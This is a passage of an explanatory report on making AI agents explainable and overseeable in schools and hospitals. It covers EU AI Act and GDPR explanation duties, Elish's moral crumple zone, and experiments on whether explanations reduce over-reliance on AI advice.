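Nobody seems to have tested a short summary like this with teachers. The nearest thing is the tool described in *TeachTune* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2024), which teachers use to design a tutor and review its conversations with simulated students who have different knowledge and personalities. Teachers can explore many cases, but they have to work out the general pattern themselves.

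Simulated pupils may not behave like real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues) points out that researchers have done little to measure how realistic they are. A language model playing a confused child may write complete sentences and accept the first good hint, which would make the tutor look better than it is. Developers should base the five simulated pupils on real conversations where they have permission, and teachers should check that these pupils seem realistic.

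A good test would give one group of teachers ten minutes to read the summary and another group ten minutes to chat with the tutor. Both groups would then predict how the tutor would respond to new pupils.

A teacher who finds a problem also needs a way to fix it. *ELEVATE* (2026) lets teachers set a virtual tutor's topics, reading level and how much help it may give. The server enforces these settings, so they do not depend on how a pupil words a request. *PIVOT* (2026) also explores simple controls, which steer a tutor towards hints, questions or direct explanations. After any change, the developer should test the tutor with the five pupils again, because a tutor that stops giving away answers might start frustrating pupils who are truly stuck.

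### What schools and parents need

A school has weeks to decide whether to adopt a tutor and is accountable for the result, but it may have nobody who understands reinforcement learning. It needs different information for each decision:

| Decision | What the school needs |
|---|---|
| Approve the system | The ages and subjects the developer tested, what the system counts as success, the summary of typical pupils and the results for low-performing pupils |
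| Restrict it | A list of what each feature does, which ones staff can switch off and what pupils would lose |
| Respond to a complaint | The system's estimate of the pupil, the answers behind it, what the system chose as a result and who can correct it |

EU law also treats some educational AI as high-risk, which brings further duties.

Parents mostly need to know what the system decides about their child, whether a teacher checks it and how to object. Suppose a parent asks why their son has been doing easy fractions for three weeks. The school might answer, "The program gave Leo easier questions because he got four of his last six wrong, but he left two of those four blank when his tablet lost its connection. His teacher has retested him and moved him up." The school could not have found this mistake if it could see only Leo's final score.

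Without this kind of information, a school's main option may be to ban a whole category of software. In September 2026, New York City began a one-year ban on student use of generative AI through eighth grade (about age 13 or 14). It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). The ban also bars teachers from using AI for grading, according to a presentation described in Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026). Also in September, Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported.

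A ban is easy to explain, and it is a reasonable precaution if a district doesn't know how its software treats children. But the term "generative AI" describes how a program produces text, regardless of how much the program decides. New York's ban covers chatbots and tutors that respond to prompts, but it might not cover a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose exercises, even though that program could have more influence over what a child learns.

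Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that when New York officials announced the ban, they said they were switching off AI features in 38 programs but did not name them. They also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using. A public list of the programs, the year groups that use them and the choices each one makes would let parents see what had changed and help the city decide which features to allow again when the year ends.

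## Legal duties to explain and to oversee

Two European Union laws create duties to explain that apply to vehicles, healthcare and education. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers decisions that computers make about people based on their personal data. The United States relies more on rules for each field, such as the FDA's guidance on clinical software.

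The AI Act splits its duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For a tutoring program, the school is the deployer. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

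| System | Why it is or isn't covered | Articles 13 and 14 (information and oversight) | Article 86 (explanation of a decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis software that recommends doses | Medical device | From 2 August 2028 | No |
| Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Tutor that assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their learning | Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
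| Driving software in a robotaxi | Left to vehicle law | Not directly | No |
| Safety software that manages road traffic | Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | No, by a specific exception |

The first row assumes that medical device law requires an outside body to assess the software, as it usually does for software that recommends treatment. Even for these devices, the duties may be reduced. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the European Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. The Commission can then limit many of the Act's requirements for those devices, including Articles 13 and 14, so a company developing sepsis software can't yet be sure what it will have to produce.

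Under the amended Act, sector laws for vehicles are expected to include requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Those articles cover the duties on information and oversight but not the right to an explanation, which is in Article 86.

In education, Annex III covers decisions about admission, the evaluation of learning outcomes and the monitoring of pupils during tests, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The evaluation category includes systems that use the results to guide learning, so it probably covers a program that estimates a pupil's skills and picks the next exercise. A chatbot that only answers pupils' questions may fall outside this category.

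### When the duties start

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Providers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as "sufficiently transparent".

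Article 86 took effect on the general date in August, since the amendment did not postpone it. But the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Someone who asks for an explanation before then may be told that no system is legally high-risk yet, so the right probably has little practical effect for now.

If a provider puts a system on the market before its deadline, the high-risk rules apply only after its design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy sepsis software in 2027 and still be using it in 2035 without the documents that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

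### Information for the deployer and oversight during use

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider also has to supply instructions for use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover:

- what the system is for
- how accurate it is, and what could make it less accurate
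- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- how people should oversee it
- how to collect and interpret its logs, where relevant

Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how well the system works for particular groups. The provider of the fractions tutor in the earlier example might have to disclose that it often gives easier maths to pupils who are still learning English. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not guarantee a reason for every recommendation. Article 13 does not mention agent summaries, but a summary with counts would be a good way to show a system's limitations.

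Article 14 concerns the person who supervises the system while it is running. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the provider must enable this person to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults.
2. Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
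4. Decide not to use the system, or override its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system safely.

Deployers have their own duty under Article 26, which *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises as giving supervisors the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendment relaxed a more general duty to train staff, so organisations now need only take measures to support "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

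A provider might try to satisfy the second item on the list with a warning not to trust the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness. They argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and setting cause over-reliance. A general warning also doesn't help a supervisor identify which advice is wrong. That takes specific evidence, such as a missing reading or a conflict between two sensors.

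### Automated decisions and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and to information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. This right mainly concerns decisions that involve no meaningful human input and have legal or similarly significant effects.

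The EU Court of Justice clarified the right on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and an Austrian court eventually referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

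The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not use either to work out why they got their result. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome.

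For example, Leo's parents could have the full formula the tutoring program uses to update its estimate of his skills and still not know that it kept him on easy fractions because it had counted blank answers as wrong. A more useful explanation would be: "The program counted two blank answers as mistakes. Without them, it would have moved Leo to the next topic." The school could say this only if somebody had rerun the program without those answers. A plausible reason from a language model would not be enough, because the Court requires an account of the principles *actually* applied, which in effect means the explanation must be faithful.

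Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. National law cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always come first. A developer should therefore keep a full technical record for the authorities and a plain account for the person affected.

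### Decisions that a person makes with AI advice

The GDPR right is weaker when a person makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. A teacher who over-relies on a program, approving every placement it suggests, could bring those placements within the same rule.

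Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions that a deployer bases on an AI system's output, even when a human is in charge. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Assigning a child a single exercise on fractions is unlikely to qualify, but placing the child in a lower set might.

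Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues in an analysis that overlap with the GDPR may therefore limit the article's practical effect. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, "the teacher considered an AI recommendation" would be a poor explanation, because it gives a parent nothing to dispute.

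These rules leave a gap in hospitals. Article 86 may give patients a right to an explanation when triage software sends them to the back of the queue, but not when they receive a dangerous dose recommended by sepsis software, because it does not cover medical devices. The GDPR right may not apply to the dose either if a doctor made the decision, so the patient has to rely on national medical law and the hospital's own policy.

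### A checklist for three kinds of explanation

An organisation can comply with one of these duties and wrongly assume that it has met the others. For example, a manual written for the hospital does not help a doctor on a night shift, and neither the manual nor the information on the doctor's screen gives an explanation to a patient who complains.

| | Documentation for the deployer | Support for the supervisor | Account for the affected person |
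|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Article 13 | Articles 14 and 26 | Article 86 or the GDPR |
| Who must provide it | The provider | The provider designs it; the deployer supplies trained staff | The deployer, or whoever controls the personal data |
| When | Before use and after relevant updates | While the system is running | After a decision, usually on request |
| What to check | Does it give the system's purpose, error rates, weak groups and known risks? | Can the supervisor see a problem, understand it and stop the system in time? | Does it give the system's role, the main reasons and the data that mattered? |
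| What is not enough | A general claim of accuracy | A stop button and a warning about over-reliance | A formula, or a copy of the manual |

The three also depend on each other. A school can't explain a decision to a parent if the provider hasn't told it how to read the logs. Before signing the contract, the school should therefore ask the provider for a sample explanation of one decision and check that a parent can understand it.

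### Elish's moral crumple zone

A supervisor can be legally responsible for a system without having much control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

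Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, software and operators. The operator often still has to step in when something goes wrong, but has less influence over events than before. After an accident, people look for someone who could have acted differently, and the operator is the easiest to identify.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators made mistakes partly because of a misleading display that somebody else had designed.

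Suppose a doctor on a night shift supervises an agent that adjusts vasopressor doses for 12 patients. It changes each dose every ten minutes, or 72 changes an hour in total. Each change takes effect after 30 seconds unless the doctor presses stop. If the doctor spent 83 seconds on each change, the average time per case in the 2023 prescribing experiment, checking an hour's changes would take about 100 minutes.

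A blood-pressure sensor comes loose and gives a false low reading, so the agent triples the patient's dose of vasopressor. The screen shows "Blood pressure low, increasing vasopressor" while the doctor is treating somebody else. The higher dose damages the patient's heart. The log records that the system displayed the change and that the doctor did not override it.

The doctor had neither the time to check the change nor any sign that the reading was false, although the hospital can point out that it trained the doctor, warned against over-reliance and provided a stop button. By Elish's argument, blaming the doctor would draw attention away from the hospital, which set the workload, and from the manufacturer, which left the sensor's condition off the screen. Article 14 also gives the doctor a defence, because it requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system.

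The doctor would bear much more responsibility if the agent had held the dose steady and asked the doctor to check a possible loose sensor, and the doctor had approved the increase without looking despite having ten free minutes. The doctor would then have had the time, information and power to prevent the harm. Elish's argument is a reason to examine how much control a supervisor really had, but it does not excuse every supervisor.

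### Why organisations still name a responsible person

There is still a good case for naming someone as responsible. If nobody is, the hospital and the manufacturer can blame each other, and neither has much reason to prevent the next accident. A clinical director who has to sign the approval is more likely to ask how many changes one doctor can check. A doctor who is responsible for the doses has a reason to check them carefully and to refuse an unsafe workload.

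Naming a responsible person works only if that person can change something. The night doctor cannot hire more staff or redesign the screen. If the hospital can discipline the doctor and carry on as before, naming the doctor gives it less reason to be careful. The director who approved the workload should therefore be responsible for it, and the doctor should answer for decisions made with enough time and information. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". An organisation that sees oversight this way may add a supervisor when it should fix the system.

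If the main danger is unfairly blaming the supervisor, the record of an incident should include what the supervisor could see, how long they had to respond, what else they were doing and who chose those conditions. If the main danger is that nobody takes responsibility, the record should include who made each important decision and why. An investigator needs both kinds of information, and the same log can hold them.

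Explanations can also make a moral crumple zone worse. If the agent had displayed a full page of reasons for every change, the hospital could have claimed that the doctor was fully informed, although nobody could have read 72 pages an hour. Before relying on an explanation to help a supervisor, the hospital should measure how long people take to read and check it during a normal shift. If the doctor can't keep up, the agent should make fewer changes, stay within narrow dose limits and hold the dose steady whenever a reading looks wrong.

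## Testing whether an explanation helps

A doctor can read an explanation quickly, like it and still prescribe the wrong dose. To find out whether the explanation helps, a team has to compare the decisions people make with and without it, particularly when the agent is wrong.

### More correct decisions, but more harm

Suppose an agent advises on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. People can only accept or reject its advice, and rejecting it leads to the right decision only in the 20 cases where the advice is wrong.

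| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 10 = 70 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Cost, if following bad advice costs 5 and rejecting good advice costs 1 | (10 × 5) + 20 = 70 | (16 × 5) + 8 = 88 |

With the explanations, people reject good advice 12 fewer times but accept bad advice six more times. They make six more correct decisions overall, but the total harm rises from 70 to 88. The explanations do more harm than good whenever accepting bad advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting good advice.

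With explanations, people also get worse at telling good advice from bad. They accept 90% of the right advice, up from 75% without explanations, and 80% of the wrong advice, up from 50%.

The answer changes again if the agent is more reliable. If it were right in 95 cases and people accepted advice at the same rates, explanations would reduce the total harm from 36.25 to 29.5. A team therefore can't judge an explanation without knowing how often the agent is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

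The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why the comparison should include the agent's accuracy on its own. The four groups got 61.8% to 66.9% of their decisions right, but would have got 75% right by accepting every recommendation. People overrode the AI 30.5% of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases they rejected correct advice.

### A test procedure

1. State the decision that the explanation should improve, who makes it and what each mistake costs. The team should also decide in advance which result would make it drop the explanation.
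2. Include cases where the agent is wrong. An agent with a 5% error rate makes about one mistake in 20 cases, so the team should add more mistakes, then weight the results to match the real rate. Some mistakes should be subtle, unlike the extreme doses in the simulated ward. Some explanations should be wrong too, since wrong messages made people less comfortable relying on a car that drove correctly.
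3. Randomly assign people to work without the agent, with its advice alone, with advice and a simple baseline, or with advice and the explanation. The baseline could be one line about how certain the agent is. For an agent summary, it could be randomly chosen clips.
4. Recruit people who would really use the explanation, and give them the amount of time they would have at work.
5. Measure how long each decision takes as well as whether it is correct.

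When testing an explanation, it is important to include a group that gets the AI's advice without the explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI predictions made people more accurate, and adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. If the study had only compared explained predictions with no AI, the explanations would have seemed to cause the improvement that came from the predictions.

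The test also needs enough people. Mishra and colleagues had 60 in each group, making 16 decisions each, and could reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points or more between two groups. With 20 doctors in each group and similar variation between them, a hospital could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points or more.

A team with few participants can have each person work through all the conditions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used this design with nine sonographers and a doctor, who estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images at each stage. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with its predictions and 14.3 with explanations as well. The last improvement could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. Some participants did worse with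 explanations, so a team should look at individual results as well as the average.

### What to measure

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on people's opinions of explanations and should measure what people can do with the explanations. The right measure depends on the decision the explanation is meant to support.

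| Measure | What people do | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Say what the agent will do in a given state | Easy to guess if the agent usually does the same thing | Passengers, drivers |
| Picking the better agent | Study two agents and choose one | People can choose correctly without knowing either agent's faults | Committees, buyers |
| Spotting failures | Find the cause of a mistake, or say where the agent will make one | The team must already know the answer | Investigators, regulators |
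| Reliance | Accept or reject right and wrong advice | Needs a correct answer for each case | Clinicians, teachers |
| Workload | Rate how demanding the task was | Low effort can mean that people stopped checking | Anyone short of time |
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation | People can like an explanation that doesn't help | Designers |

An explanation can reveal the answer to a prediction test. If a car announces "slowing for a hidden crossing", a passenger can predict that it will slow down without understanding the car. The test should therefore use a new situation, such as a parked van on a street with no crossing.

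*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find the cause of an agent's failure. The agent tried to make coffee in a game, but the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. All 70 participants watched a video and saw four snapshots of the agent's progress. One group also saw generated pictures of how each scene should have looked for the agent to act correctly. That group identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the other group and about 6% for guessing.

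People with the extra pictures took about as long per failure as people without them (3.55 minutes compared with 3.68) and reported less workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of six questions. But the researchers had deliberately trained the agents narrowly enough that small changes confused them, so finding the cause of a failure could be harder with a more capable agent.

User satisfaction is the least reliable measure of whether an explanation helps. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people learned about US Social Security choices from an agent that knew more than they did. They reported satisfaction even with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to their test scores. A tutoring company should be especially wary of satisfaction ratings, because its learners also know less than the agent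 teaching them.

### Identifying the goal of a Pac-Man agent

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning. It cites a survey of 74 papers on such explanations, only 16 of which included a user study.

The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and then ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each method, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

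| Method | What people saw | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity explanation | A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal action description | The agent's next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
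| SARFA | A map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing for all four goals only with the video. The reward chart worked well for just one goal, losing a life (50.5%), probably because that was the only one with negative rewards. People did poorly with the two methods that explain only the next action, which is unsurprising because moving left could help an agent eat a dot or escape a ghost.

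People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to which method worked. They felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward chart led to the second most correct answers, but people rated their understanding of it lowest.

Confidence in individual answers was only weakly related to accuracy. With the video, people were right 60.3% of the time when very confident and 31.2% when unconfident. With the description of the next action, very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS experiments also found that confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy.

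These results support using clips to show what an agent is trying to achieve, but they don't show that the other methods are useless. A driver may need to know only the next action. Some participants also found the task or the explanations confusing. Developers, who would use such methods to find faults, might do better than the public.

### What explanations add to advice

Other recent experiments suggest that explanations often make people more confident but not more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages.

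Fluent explanations from a language model can make over-reliance worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, largely because they followed more of its wrong predictions, but their overall accuracy did not change. People took longest with the most persuasive explanations, so a longer decision time does not prove that they are checking the advice.

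Results seem better in medical imaging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported an improvement, and four found no significant change. But some of this improvement may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. For example, one study reported that the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI and explanations together, which doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations added no further improvement.

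### Prompts that make people think first

Changing when people see the advice can reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

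The researchers analysed results from 199 people. This is how well they found the right ingredient:

| | Correct in all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Prompts to think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance, but people still did much better without the AI in cases it got wrong. Accuracy across all cases barely changed, which suggests that people with prompts also followed correct advice slightly less often. That trade-off is worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

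People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so choosing the most popular design could lead to more mistakes. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the prompts significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy mental effort.

Such a prompt could suit a doctor choosing a dose, but not a driver who has seven seconds to avoid a crash.

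### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 participants in total. People had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

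The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, but not clearly in small or medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than the answer alone because people had to trace them through the maze. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI's wrong answers. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

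*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that an explanation improves an individual decision only if it helps the person check whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where the explanation made checking possible, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but advice with a confidence score and no explanation also worked.

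Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were available, which could have influenced their choices. Their argument still explains why a list of influential measurements helps so little. The AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one, and either way the person still has to solve the problem.

Fok and Weld also argue that when someone makes a single decision, being able to check the AI's answer matters more than having a faithful explanation of how the AI reached it. A valid path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do, which matters to anyone who works with the same agent every day. An investigator also needs a faithful explanation to find out what caused a failure.

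An explanation can't prove that a recommended sepsis dose is correct, but it can make parts of the advice easy to check, such as how recent the patient's readings are.

### Scoring decisions without a known right answer

A test of reliance on sepsis advice also needs a fair way to score decisions. Fok and Weld object to judging decisions by their outcomes, because two patients with identical records could receive the same treatment and only one survive. They prefer to judge whether the person followed the AI when it was *expected* to do better than that person would. A hospital could estimate this by having a panel of experts rate how doctors and the software handle similar cases, without telling the panel which plan the software recommended.

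Relying on an AI only when it is right does not guarantee good decisions. In one example from Fok and Weld, two people can always tell when an AI is right, but it is right only 10% of the time. Alone, one person is 80% accurate and the other is 50% accurate. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%. A team should therefore report the quality of the final decisions as well as how appropriately people relied on the AI.

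### Signs of failure and what to do

| Sign | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rises, but people predict the agent's actions no better | The explanation sounds good but contains little they can use | Show clips or facts that distinguish what the agent will do from what people expect, then test again on new situations |
| People accept wrong advice more often or more quickly | The explanation reassures them, so they stop checking | Ask for their own decision first, and point out missing or conflicting data |
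| The average improves, but some people do worse | The explanation confuses them or conflicts with how they work | Interview them, and consider making the explanation optional |
| The evidence comes from students or game agents | Professionals have different knowledge, time pressure and responsibilities | Repeat the test with professionals and realistic cases |

To detect the second problem, the team has to record decision times separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose explanations cut doctors' time per case from 80 seconds to 60. That is useful if they accept good advice sooner. But if their time on wrong advice falls from 90 seconds to 50 and they accept more of it, the explanations are making them less careful.

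Results from games are still useful for choosing which designs to test first, because games are cheap and researchers know what the agent was trying to do. But researchers can't use these results to predict whether a doctor will do better or worse than the public. A doctor may notice a dangerous dose that a student would miss, but may have no time to read the explanation that helped the student. A hospital with too few doctors for a reliable test could run the same cases with other hospitals and combine the results.
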